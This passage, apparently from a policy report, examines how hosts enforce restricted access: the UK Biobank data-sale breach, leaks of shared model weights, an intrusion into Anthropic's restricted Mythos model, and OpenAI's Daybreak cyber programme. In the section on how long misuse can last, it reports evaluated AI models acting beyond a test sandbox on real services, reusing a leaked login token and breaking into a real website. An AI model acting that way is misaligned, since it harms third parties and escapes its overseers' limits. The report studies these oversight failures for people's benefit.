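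This doesn't clear the Beijing hospital, because nobody has explained how identifiers from its project got into the screenshot. The seller might have had data from two projects, or might have copied the screenshot from elsewhere, such as code a researcher had posted online. The dataset that pointed to Shanghai also seems to have reached UK Biobank through the Beijing hospital, so it isn't independent evidence.

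It was reasonable to suspend the two hospitals while UK Biobank investigated. Calling the suspension a ban before the investigation had finished is harder to justify, although UK Biobank says it may revisit the decision. The China-Japan Union Hospital has even stronger grounds for complaint, because it was a collaborator on the Beijing project and the committee presents no evidence that anyone there handled the leaked data. By 1 June the committee had recorded no ban on the Shanghai hospital, whose project had received the dataset.

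A fourth report, on 25 April, concerned MUMDATA, a Chinese company that offers training in medical data analysis. An anonymous informant accused it of using participants' records without permission. UK Biobank couldn't link the informant's sample to a particular project, but it traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to a project at Soochow University. It demanded that the university have the data removed and explain its relationship with the company.

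### Who the sanctions reached

UK Biobank first called the penalties suspensions. In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, its chief executive told participants that the listings were a clear breach of contract and that the three institutions and the individuals involved had lost access. By June, UK Biobank was calling the penalties bans and requiring the Xiangya and Tongji hospitals to close their other projects.

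The sanctions were quick, but they didn't reach the people accused of selling the data. Neither the postgraduate nor the temporary employee was a registered user, so they had no access to revoke and had signed nothing with UK Biobank. Their hospitals could discipline them, though the committee doesn't say whether either hospital did. UK Biobank's agreement allows it to claim uncapped damages from an institution that shares data with outsiders, but the committee mentions no such claim.

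The ICO might be able to act against a seller. On 29 April its criminal investigators contacted UK Biobank to find out whether someone else had committed an offence under section 170, which prohibits knowingly or recklessly disclosing personal data without permission. Even if the ICO had enough evidence to prosecute, it might struggle to bring a suspect in China before an English court.

*UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (Nature, 2026) argues for an international accord that combines real-time auditing with legal accountability and proportionate sanctions. A host can audit its own platform in real time without such an accord. Cooperation between governments would matter more for punishing a seller abroad.

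Banning whole hospitals may also make the next breach harder to detect. The person who sent the first email asked to remain anonymous, and a researcher who reports a colleague could lose their own access if UK Biobank bans their employer. Since a tip exposed this breach and UK Biobank's own monitoring didn't, it has good reason to let innocent researchers who report a breach move their projects to another institution.

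### Whether anyone obtained the data

In one of the first reports, Ian Murray, then the technology minister, told MPs that at least one dataset appeared to cover all 500,000 participants, but that no one was believed to have bought anything from the three listings (Murray, 2026, *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*). He was relying on what Alibaba had told the government.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because sellers on Xianyu have to deliver data by other means, such as a cloud drive, and they could take payment elsewhere too. UK Biobank's contractor obtained five datasets connected with listings on the site. Four contained public statistics, but one appeared to contain participants' records. If the contractor could get a copy, someone else might have done so without leaving a trace on Xianyu.

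The records didn't contain names or addresses, but they could include a person's sex, month and year of birth, and lifestyle habits. According to AP's *Health data of 500,000 members of a UK project offered for sale* (2026), Murray couldn't completely guarantee that nobody could be identified. He also said that the institutions had downloaded the data legitimately, but the committee later concluded that the export itself had broken the rules.

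### Old downloads and unconfirmed deletions

UK Biobank also had a problem with data held outside the platform. Before August 2024, about 1,500 institutions could download data, under agreements that required them to delete it when their projects ended. Despite reminders, about 700 institutions whose agreements had expired had not confirmed that they had deleted it.

If all 700 were among the 1,500, nearly half of the institutions that could download data had failed to confirm deletion. The share must be higher among those whose confirmation was due, because some of the 1,500 still had projects running. In April 2026 about 1,200 projects with downloaded data were unfinished, and UK Biobank had exempted about 200 institutions from the download restrictions.

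An institution may have deleted its copy without confirming it, for example if the lead researcher retired or ignored the email. Facebook learned that even a confirmation doesn't prove every copy is gone. UK Biobank knew from the missing paperwork which institutions were late, but it failed to sanction them and let the list grow to 700.

If each of 1,500 institutions had even a 0.1% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 78%, by the earlier formula for independent leaks.

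Some copies had already leaked by accident. Journals often ask researchers to publish the code behind their results, and some researchers posted participants' data on GitHub along with their code. UK Biobank confirmed in March 2026 that this had happened dozens of times, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* (2026).

The Guardian's investigation that month found one file with hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 people. The Guardian's journalists tested the file with one participant's consent and found a matching record using only the person's month and year of birth and the details of a major operation, according to GeekWeek's *Alarm wokół UK Biobank. Badacze mogli przypadkowo publikować wrażliwe dane zdrowotne*.

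UK Biobank sent about 80 legal notices between July and December 2025 to have such data removed from GitHub, which it says led to the removal of hundreds of repositories (folders of code). It sent about twice as many notices in those six months as NIH recorded violations in 11 years. The two figures count different things, but a host can search public code and can't search files on a university's server. Some of the data remained in other archives after the notices.

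The committee's solution is for researchers to hold fewer downloaded files, because they can't accidentally publish a file they don't have. This is better than relying on penalties for carelessness, but it requires UK Biobank to verify that researchers have deleted their copies. The committee recommends audits that focus on the riskiest cases.

### Closing the platform to everyone

On 23 April, UK Biobank suspended the whole platform at the government's request, which stopped researchers' unfinished computing jobs. It emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them about the suspension and said it expected the platform back in early May.

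The suspension was meant to prevent more exports, but it hurt honest researchers much as a penalty would. Some wrote to UK Biobank about thesis deadlines and funded projects they might miss. It was poorly targeted as a deterrent because it hurt researchers who had followed the rules as much as those who hadn't. Even the person who reported the breach may have lost access.

UK Biobank could have avoided some of this by checking files manually before April. It estimated that doing so at its scale would take more than 80 full-time staff. By the earlier estimate for OpenSAFELY, two checkers need at most about an hour between them for a typical request. Eighty people who each spent 140 hours a month on checks could therefore handle

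80 × 140 = 11,200 requests a month

That is roughly one request for every two or three of the 28,582 researchers. If each checker cost £50,000 a year, the service would cost £4 million annually. This would be a large sum for a charity, but the research foundation Wellcome had given £20 million to set up the platform, and checking outputs is part of what makes such a platform secure.

Collins originally planned to reopen with a strict limit on file sizes and daily monitoring of exports. A size limit protects health records less well than model weights. A table with 20 fields of ten characters for 500,000 people is about 100 MB, and compression would make it smaller. A thief could also take only the most valuable fields.

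### What has changed since June

UK Biobank then adopted a stricter plan. In *UKB-RAP*, a notice to researchers, Collins (2026) announced a phased return from September, with nobody able to download results at first. A small manual checking service would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027. UK Biobank also extended every project by six months to make up for the closure.

The notice also introduced a more useful sanction. Researchers and institutions can return only if they have completed their training, submitted their annual reports and confirmed the deletion of data from finished projects. UK Biobank can enforce this without identifying who broke the rules, because institutions that want access have to come forward. The condition should produce many of the 700 missing confirmations, but institutions that no longer need the platform have little reason to reply. UK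 Biobank still needs audits to check whether the confirmations are true.

Collins also warned that posting participants' data with code would count as a material breach and lead to sanctions. UK Biobank seems to be following through. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* reports that, after outside experts had approved the platform's security, some researchers were still barred because they hadn't removed participants' data from their private code repositories. It also describes new controls, including mandatory two-factor authentication and automatic logout after 15 minutes without activity. These make it harder to use a stolen password or an unattended computer, but a colleague who willingly shares an account can also share the second code.

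The reopening took much longer than planned. UK Biobank told researchers in *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* that it depended on a security assessment, approval from the bodies that supply health records, and researchers' own compliance. The platform was still closed in mid-September. On 22 October, Collins said that it had passed the assessment but was awaiting official approval, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), published on 13 November, almost seven months after the closure. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), an invitation to a user meeting on 16 December, refers to the dataset as reopening in stages.

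Some of the disruption to researchers will last longer. UK Biobank has paused additions to the platform and expects the next data release in the first half of 2027, according to its page *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026).

The ICO doesn't appear to have announced the outcome of its inquiry into the incident that UK Biobank reported, or of its separate inquiry into a possible criminal offence. If it fines UK Biobank but can't prosecute a seller, the result will resemble the Facebook case, in which the organization that had given access received the largest penalties.

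## Model weights shared with researchers: what leaked and what followed

Like UK Biobank, AI developers have sent valuable files to outsiders under restrictive terms, and several of those files reached the open internet. UK Biobank banned some hospitals, but there appears to be no public record of an AI developer penalizing anyone for a leak.

The table covers five models. GPT-2, LLaMA and the model nicknamed Miqu generate text, SDXL 0.9 generates images, and AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure of molecules.

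| Model | Who could get the weights | Time to a public leak | Source identified | Known sanction | Spread stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Four research partners at most | No reported leak | – | – | – |
| LLaMA (Meta, 2023) | Approved researchers, officials and members of civil society | About a week | Not publicly | None | No |
| SDXL 0.9 (Stability AI, 2023) | Applicants with an academic email address | Reportedly about two weeks | Not publicly | None | Apparently not |
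| Miqu (Mistral, 2024) | Early-access customers | At most about four months | A customer's employee, whom Mistral didn't name | None | No |
| AlphaFold 3 (Google DeepMind, 2024) | Approved non-commercial applicants | No reported anonymous leak; a public copy of uncertain status by September 2026 | The account that posted the copy is public | None | Copy online in September 2026 |

### Four partners for GPT-2

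When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest version because it worried that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It published the largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, nine months later. In the meantime, it let four institutions study the larger versions. Cornell University tested how readers responded to the model's text, the Middlebury Institute looked at how terrorists might use it, the University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its output.

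Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain that OpenAI gave partners the model under a signed agreement, a secure interface for sampling text from it, or both. They don't say which partners received the model itself.

The agreement's written terms were harsh. A partner's liability was unlimited, whereas even UK Biobank lifts its liability cap only for certain breaches. Partners couldn't give the model to third parties or use it commercially. They had to report on their research every four weeks and submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds. Like NIH's progress reviews, these reporting requirements might have revealed an unapproved project, but they wouldn't have revealed that someone had copied a file.

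The threat of unlimited damages was also weaker than it looked, because OpenAI would still have had to prove a loss and was already planning to publish the full model. Even full compliance by partners would not have kept the technology scarce. OpenAI said in August 2019 that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that outsiders could build one.

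No leak came to light, but four partners are far too few to show that the agreement worked. By the equation behind the 3/n rule, there would have been a 5% chance of no leaks even if each partner had a 53% chance of leaking. Solaiman and colleagues warned that adding partners would make a premature release more likely.

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 to give the field a complete example of a staged release, although others had released larger models since August. It offered the next model in the series, GPT-3, only as a hosted service, so customers had no copy of the weights to leak.

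### LLaMA's week of restricted access

Meta tried to reach many more people when it invited applications for access to LLaMA in February 2023. LLaMA was a family of four models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. *Runaway LLaMA* describes how a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, soon posted a BitTorrent link to the entire package. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from each other, so there is no central copy for a developer to remove.

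Vice called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta didn't deny the leak and said it stood by sharing its models with researchers. Someone also submitted the torrent link to the project's GitHub page, along with a link to Meta's application form, apparently to mock the vetting.

Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker, who used the name "llamanon", had left a unique identifier in the upload, and that Meta had included such codes to track down leakers. If so, Meta could have matched the code to an approved applicant within minutes. But the claim is unconfirmed, and Meta doesn't appear to have said whether the copies carried individual codes. Such a code would identify only an application, not the person who leaked the file.

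The magazine also noted that the torrent still worked several days later and that Meta had taken no visible action. Meta later sent takedown demands but eventually abandoned them. There appears to be no record of Meta naming the leaker, suing anyone or banning an institution.

Meta could have chosen its recipients well and still had a leak within a week. Suppose 1,000 people had the file in that first week, though Meta published no figure. If each of them had just a one-in-1,400 chance of leaking it that week, the chance of at least one leak would be about even. A vetting process that admitted nobody more likely to leak than that would be quite good but still inadequate.

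Under the same assumption, GPT-2's clean record is less impressive. If each of its four partners had been one person with the same weekly risk, and had held the file for the full nine months, the chance of a leak would have been about 10%. With ten people at each partner, it would have been about 66%. The risk therefore depends more on the number of people with access, which OpenAI didn't report, than on the number of agreements.

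LLaMA's research-only restriction served little purpose by July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2, a successor that most people and companies could download and use commercially if they accepted its licence.

### SDXL 0.9 was a few weeks early

In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before publishing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

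Stability AI nevertheless chose light vetting for SDXL 0.9 in June 2023. It asked researchers to apply through Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, while logged in with an academic email address, which most university students have. The *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* permitted only non-commercial research. The permission was personal to the recipient, who could not distribute, publish or host the weights.

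Copies of the model reportedly began circulating in early July. Stability AI doesn't appear to have publicly identified the source or punished anyone. A year later, Hugging Face still had a third-party copy of the model's page, including the clause against hosting the model.

A lawsuit would have made little sense, because Stability AI had said when it launched version 0.9 that it intended to release version 1.0 openly in mid-July. The open release came on 26 July, so the leak gave outsiders a preliminary version about three weeks before they could legally download a better one. The leak may have spoiled the launch and deprived Stability AI of some useful feedback, but a court would have struggled to estimate damages for either.

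### Mistral's watermarked copy

In late January 2024 a language model called "Miqu" appeared on 4chan and Hugging Face. It performed so well that people suspected it came from the French company Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it did. According to VentureBeat, he said an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a watermarked and quantised copy of an old model (one with its weights rounded to make the file smaller).

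These recipients were customers, not researchers, but the case is useful because a developer publicly claimed to know the source of the leak. Mensch didn't say whether Mistral had identified the source from the watermark, or whether each customer's copy had a different one. He said Mistral had made the model for a few selected customers, so the company could have asked each of them. Miqu is therefore weak evidence that marks in weights work outside the laboratory.

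Mensch's response was unusually relaxed. He appears to have proposed crediting Mistral in a thread on the uploader's Hugging Face page, titled *Might consider attribution*. Commenters congratulated him on the publicity and urged him to publish the unrounded weights. One of them guessed that the uploader didn't have those weights. Another asked for the name of the "ex-employee", but that description seems to have been a guess or a joke, since Mistral announced no dismissal. The thread was still online in December 2024.

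Mistral might have penalized the customer privately, for instance by ending its access, and the customer might have disciplined its employee, but secret penalties would have done little to deter others.

Mensch described the model as old, but customers can't have had it for long. Mistral built it from Meta's Llama 2 and finished the main stage of training in September 2023, about four months before the leak. The Decoder reported that in most early tests by outside users, the model equalled or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest openly released model. It sometimes beat Mistral Medium, a newer model that Mistral was selling as a hosted service. So the leak gave away something of commercial value. Still, Mistral's reputation rested partly on open releases, and in April 2024 it openly released a larger version of Mixtral.

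### AlphaFold 3's numbered files

Google DeepMind began accepting requests for AlphaFold 3's weights in November 2024, with more explicit arrangements for tracing leaks. It tells applicants on the request form that each weights file contains an identifier specific to their submission. It may also keep the form and time-stamped download records to monitor compliance and investigate violations. The identifier can deter leaks only if applicants know about it, and they learn about it before they receive the file.

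The form lets recipients share the weights within their own organisation, subject to the terms, so the identifier wouldn't always point to the person responsible for a leak.

Google's rules may already have been breached. By early September 2026, anyone could download a compressed copy of AlphaFold 3's weights from Hugging Face. The account that posted it, sokrypton, states in *LocalFold browser weights* that the 265 MB folder holds DeepMind's own parameters, converted to run in a web browser, and that anyone who downloads them accepts Google's terms. But those terms prohibit recipients from publishing the weights and allow people to use them only if they received them directly from Google.

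Google may have given permission, in which case this is not a leak. Another sokrypton page, *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package*, offers seven similar models but excludes AlphaFold 3's parameters, explaining that Google requires people to request them directly. The account's owner therefore knew the rule, but Google could still have made an exception later. Google is not known to have responded publicly.

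If Google didn't agree to the posting, it hardly needs a fingerprint to trace it, because it can see which account posted the file. It would only have to decide whether to demand removal and impose a penalty. It would matter that any demand for removal came soon, because Hugging Face doesn't track downloads of this model and Google couldn't tell how many copies had already been downloaded.

The conversion also shows a weakness of numbered files. It rounds each weight to five bits, so each block of weights can contain only 32 different values. If Google stores the identifier as a label in the original file, the converted copy has probably lost it. An identifier spread across the weights might survive the rounding, but Google hasn't said which method it uses.

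### What the lack of an anonymous leak can show

The press does not seem to have reported an anonymous leak of AlphaFold 3's weights like LLaMA's. Google hasn't published how many people have the weights, so how reassuring this is depends on a guess at that number. If 1,000 recipients had produced no leak, the 3/n rule would put the leak rate below about 0.3% per recipient over the whole period, assuming someone would have noticed any leak.

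That would be much better than the imagined LLaMA recipients. A one-in-1,400 weekly risk adds up to about 6% over the 22 months from November 2024 to September 2026. Google's fingerprints may explain some of such a difference, but lower demand for a leaked copy could explain much of it.

Academics can request the AlphaFold 3 weights from Google DeepMind for free, and the company aims to answer within two or three business days. It also runs a free website for non-commercial predictions. People at drug companies, which Google excludes, have the most to gain from a leaked copy. They would have good reason to keep it secret, so a leak to them probably wouldn't reach the press.

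Companies also have legal alternatives. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that drug companies fund OpenFold, a project that reproduces AlphaFold's methods openly, because they don't want to depend on Google. All seven models on sokrypton's other page are licensed for commercial use. In a test on one small artificial protein, AlphaFold 3's prediction was off by 0.61 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), against 0.52 for Boltz-2, from MIT, and 0.67 for ByteDance's Protenix-v2. A test on one easy protein doesn't show that the models are equally good, but a company might well accept a slightly worse model to avoid using a stolen one.

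Of the five developers, only Google still supplies the weights without having published them openly. In June 2026 it still required individual requests. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reported a reorganisation that August, but the programme continued. In October, Google offered up to 200 European researchers direct access to AlphaFold 3 and four other scientific models, along with $3 million in computing credits. According to Qubit's *A Google európai kutatóknak is elérhetővé teszi a legfejlettebb tudományos AI-modelljeit* (2026), Google hasn't explained how it will choose the researchers.

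### Did enforcement fail, or did developers hardly try?

LLaMA is the best evidence that enforcement failed. Meta screened applicants, prohibited them from transferring the weights and sent takedown demands, but the model spread anyway. Meta evidently tried to contain the weights, so indifference alone can't explain its failure.

The missing penalties are harder to explain by a failure to detect or trace the leaks. Posting a model publicly makes the breach easy to detect, even if the leaker is anonymous, and Mistral said it knew whose employee was responsible. The only remaining term in the expected-penalty formula was the sanction, which is usually the easiest step. Mistral could have cut off the customer and announced it without going to court or proving any loss. It made no such announcement, and its chief executive joked with the people downloading the model.

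Stability AI had even less reason to pursue anyone, because it was about to replace the leaked file with a free one. So for SDXL 0.9 and Miqu, it seems more likely that the developers made little effort to punish anyone than that they tried and failed.

It is less clear whether plans for an open release explain Meta's half-hearted response to the LLaMA leak. Stability AI announced its open release before its model leaked, but Meta released Llama 2 more than four months after LLaMA leaked. Meta may always have intended to open its next model, or the leak may have persuaded it that restricting access was pointless, in which case failed enforcement led to the open release. Without Meta's internal plans, the public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

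A researcher who looked up what happened to earlier leakers would find no example of a penalty. Aleksandr Kogan told MPs that a policy nobody enforces isn't really a policy, and a recipient of model weights could make the same excuse. Developers that decide a leak isn't worth pursuing save themselves trouble but make the next developer's threats less credible.

The record is a poor guide to what a determined developer could achieve. It consists mostly of leaks that became news, while a programme that shared weights for years without incident would attract little attention. It also covers only models that their developers could tolerate losing control of. OpenAI, Stability AI and Meta each openly released the same model or a successor within nine months of restricting access, and Mistral had built Miqu as a stopgap for its first customers.

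Developers with more at stake have tended to keep the weights and offer hosted access, but outsiders can get into hosted models too. In April 2026 outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies. A security executive told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people inside those companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. Unlike a developer whose weights have leaked, Anthropic could still try to shut the intruders out, because the model was on its own servers.

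## Revoking hosted access to restricted AI models

A developer can cut off a user's access to a hosted model with little technical effort. Each request carries a credential, such as a login or an API key, and the developer's server checks that credential's permissions before running the model. Once the developer removes the permission, the next request fails. Meta could not revoke access to LLaMA this way after it had sent out the model file.

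The developer still has to notice the misuse and work out whose access to revoke. Recent cases suggest that both are harder than cutting off that access.

### Two weeks inside Mythos

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April 2026 the company announced the model and gave access to 11 outside launch partners and around 40 other organisations for defensive work. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, a small group from a private chat channel began using the model the day it was announced. One person involved apparently worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group got in by using that person's access and guessing where the model was hosted.

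Bloomberg published its story on 21 April, two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that the intrusion had spread further. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, wrote on 23 April that the group reportedly still had access. He was relying on Bloomberg's story, so Anthropic may already have shut the group out, though its inquiry was still open.

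Anthropic apparently learned of the intrusion from the press, which knew about it because the group had supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. A foreign intelligence service would have kept quiet, so this kind of access may last longer than two weeks in other cases.

It is also unclear whom Anthropic could have penalized. The intruders had signed no agreement, and the reports don't mention any accounts of theirs that Anthropic could close. Anthropic could shut down the vendor's environment, but that would also stop the vendor's legitimate work. Revoking only the employee's access would be fairer, if the logs could tie the sessions to that person.

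Routine account maintenance would not have solved this. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures*, for example, require suppliers to disable a person's credentials within one business day of that person leaving or changing jobs, and to audit access at least quarterly. Those rules should catch a forgotten account within about three months, but they do little to stop a current employee from letting friends in.

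### How long misuse can last

The time a developer leaves someone inside has three parts:

exposure = time to notice + time to decide + time to cut off

Two outside evaluators supplied some figures in July 2026, when they stopped their own tests of OpenAI's models. The models had exceeded the limits of the tests, and the people running the tests had made mistakes in setting them up, though nobody accused the evaluators of bad faith.

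The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) told models to break into a set of simulated networks. It gave them live internet access to download tools, and the filters that normally block cyberattack requests were off. In some runs, the models also acted on real services outside the simulation. AISI counted 19 such events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that a rival's model had left in public view, and registered accounts with outside companies. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI thought it might have contributed to the problem by not telling the models how they were allowed to use the internet.

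The evaluation began on 25 July. AISI's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within roughly an hour. If the misuse had started on the first day, it would have lasted about 73 hours. Noticing it in half the time would have shortened it by 36 hours, compared with only one hour for an instant cut-off.

Irregular, a security testing company, had meant to keep its tests off the internet, but a configuration error left them connected. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, which the model broke into. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July and paused the evaluations.

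OpenAI didn't have to revoke anything in either case. The person running a test can usually see trouble first, so letting the evaluator stop the test works well if the evaluator is honest and doesn't fear a ban for reporting problems. AISI took six days to tell OpenAI what it had found, and a threat of expulsion would hardly have made it quicker. OpenAI has since said that it will review "stop conditions" and incident notification for outside tests. An agreement could specify, for instance, that any attack traffic leaving the simulated network ends the session, and that the evaluator must report it within a day and won't be penalized for doing so.

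In November 2024, some of the artists testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, put a page on Hugging Face that let anyone use it. They were protesting OpenAI's use of artists for unpaid testing and publicity, and wanted people to notice. OpenAI suspended access after about three hours.

OpenAI suspended the whole early-access programme, which also cut off testers who had no part in the protest. This was a reasonable way to stop the page from working while OpenAI looked for the credentials it used, but it was a weak punishment because OpenAI released Sora to paying customers less than two weeks later.

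### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI publishes unusually detailed rules for its cybersecurity programme, which began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's filters had been hindering legitimate work because they couldn't distinguish defenders' requests from attackers'. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a trial of identity-based access to reduce this problem, while automated classifiers continued to monitor for suspicious activity. In April, OpenAI added more tiers, the highest of which included a specially trained model.

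The programme is now part of Daybreak, which OpenAI launched in May and split into two tiers in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). The table shows the arrangements as of August.

| | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended work | General use | Finding and patching flaws, analysing malware | Developing exploits, testing systems with the owner's permission |
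| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer filters | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Advanced cyber requests completed | 1.5% | 2.0% | 95.0% |

The last row comes from a test in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that used requests for things like ways round a login. The test understates the value of Blue, whose members mostly need help with more ordinary defensive tasks. But it suggests that OpenAI could seriously penalise a member without expelling them, by moving them from Red to Blue. They would lose most of the help with attacks but could still scan and patch their own code.

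An individual member needs a paid plan, a verified identity and two secure ways to sign in. One sign-in method must be a physical security key holding a credential that nobody can copy. OpenAI announced the key requirement for September 2026, and existing members had until 1 October to comply. A member can still hand the key to someone else, but can't send it in a message as they could a password.

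OpenAI has tighter rules for GPT-6 Cyber, which it announced in November for a limited number of Red customers. It says an organisation needs separate approval for the model and must use it from approved network addresses. A stolen key would therefore be much less useful outside the customer's network. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports that the model also checks in with OpenAI more often when someone makes a high-risk request.

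This monitoring has already caused a dispute. In late October OpenAI began telling Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. Some members feared they would be training a competitor. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, then told CyberScoop that members could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse. Members who don't believe him can do little but leave, since monitoring is a condition of access.

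### Whom the cut-off reaches

OpenAI can approve a person or an organisation, and an approved organisation can switch Daybreak on or off for particular projects and staff roles. A university could cut off one laboratory's access without affecting the others. OpenAI says that a project change can take up to 15 minutes and a role change about 10. The university would still need to know which laboratory had broken the terms. An API key belongs to a project, so several people may be using the same one.

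Most of the triggers for revocation that OpenAI lists for individuals are unrelated to misuse. Members can lose approval because they switched off a security setting, no longer have a qualifying key or let their paid plan lapse. Revocation in these cases is closer to an expiry than to a sanction.

A developer can only remove a group that its records let it identify. In mid-2026 the White House ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. eNCA's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off access for everyone, saying it couldn't reliably comply otherwise. To bar only foreign nationals, Anthropic would have needed to know every user's nationality, including that of its corporate customers' employees. Collecting this information would allow a narrower ban, but people who had done nothing wrong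 would lose some privacy.

### What the researcher keeps

Revoking access stops new requests but doesn't retrieve earlier outputs. OpenAI tells Daybreak members that losing access leaves their existing chats in place, so a member who had obtained a working exploit before losing access would still have it. Anyone could also save the Sora videos made through the protesters' page. Users in both cases don't have the model weights, so they can't generate more outputs once access ends.

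Knowledge is even harder to take back. A researcher who has learned which wording defeats a model's safeguards can remember it or tell a friend. To fix the weakness, the developer has to find it in the logs or learn about it from the researcher.

The threat of revocation also weakens as a project nears its end. Suppose a year's access is worth $50,000 to the professor's team. With a week to go, losing access would cost the team only about $1,000. That last week is probably also when a student would be tempted to take a copy of the results home. Barring the team from later projects would preserve some of the deterrent.

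Competition lowers the figure further, because the team loses only the difference in value between this model and the next best. If a rival's model is 80% as useful, even a first-day ban costs $10,000. OpenAI predicted in February that many providers would soon offer models capable of cyber work, including some with downloadable weights. But a researcher who studies one particular model may have no substitute.

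### Coming back under another name

A ban also has little force if the person can open another account. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own. It described reseller networks that replaced each banned account with a new one.

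That comes to about 670 exchanges per account, so closing any one of them had little effect. If a new account cost the buyer $5, all 24,000 would cost $120,000, a trivial sum for an AI company. If each account instead required a convincing identity that cost $500, they would cost $12 million. Identity checks can therefore help even if some buyers get past them, as long as they make replacement accounts expensive.

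These figures are allegations by Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the subject. They also concern ordinary accounts, which strangers can open in bulk. In a research programme with a few hundred members, 24,000 applications would stand out. Such a programme is more likely to face one banned researcher who borrows a colleague's approved account, as two of the hospitals' lead researchers say happened at UK Biobank, or who moves to another approved organisation.

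A banned member can buy another security key for a new application, so recognising them depends on the identity check. Where an organisation vets its own staff, the developer would have to give the organisation the names of people it has banned, or at least check new users against a list. Either approach raises the question of what happens to someone listed by mistake.

### The August mistakes

Some Daybreak Blue members lost access in August 2026 without having broken any rule, as far as they knew. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue (2026)*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one member wrote that their access had disappeared after more than a month, with no email or warning. Support staff blamed a technical issue and told the member to apply again. When the member reapplied, they were told that their identity couldn't be verified or that they were ineligible.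 Support then said it could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result.

A second user dated the loss to 19 August and reported a similar message. A third described exchanging more than 20 messages with an automated support system that could not provide their status or the reason it had changed. Nobody outside OpenAI can check these reports, but the company confirms that it removed access. It says it corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts. It calls this "our error" and apologizes, but it requires those members to reapply under its current rules and doesn't promise to restore their access.

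The explanation does not make clear whether the fault wiped out valid approvals or approved people who didn't qualify. If it wiped out valid approvals, OpenAI should have restored them. A fresh review makes sense only if the fault approved unqualified people, in which case OpenAI was right to remove them. Members could not tell which case applied to them.

A month earlier, another user had complained in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification (2026)* that OpenAI had removed their access because they no longer had an eligible paid plan. OpenAI's email invited them to contact Support if this was an error. The user said Support told them it couldn't override the verification result.

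Mistakes like these annoy people and weaken deterrence. Researchers gain less by complying if they sometimes lose access anyway. The mistakes also make it harder for others to tell why someone was removed. Suppose a programme drops 100 members in a year for expired plans and faulty checks, and five for breaking the rules. Anyone who hears that a colleague was cut off and assumes an innocent cause will be right about 95% of the time. That assumption protects the 100 from suspicion, but it also spares the five most of the embarrassment that Nagin thinks is responsible for much of the deterrence.

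### Researchers who criticize their host

A developer can also revoke access because it dislikes the research, and researchers can fear that it will. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) examined six AI companies and interviewed outside researchers for *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation.

Harrington and Vermeulen draw on Longpre and colleagues, who reported in their 2024 safe-harbour proposal that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Midjourney closed several paid accounts of researchers checking whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted material, without a refund. This case is uncomfortable because the researchers were collecting evidence that could be used against the company in court.

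Facebook set a precedent in 2021 when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its site. It cited its privacy settlement with the FTC, but an FTC official replied publicly that the settlement didn't bar exceptions for good-faith research.

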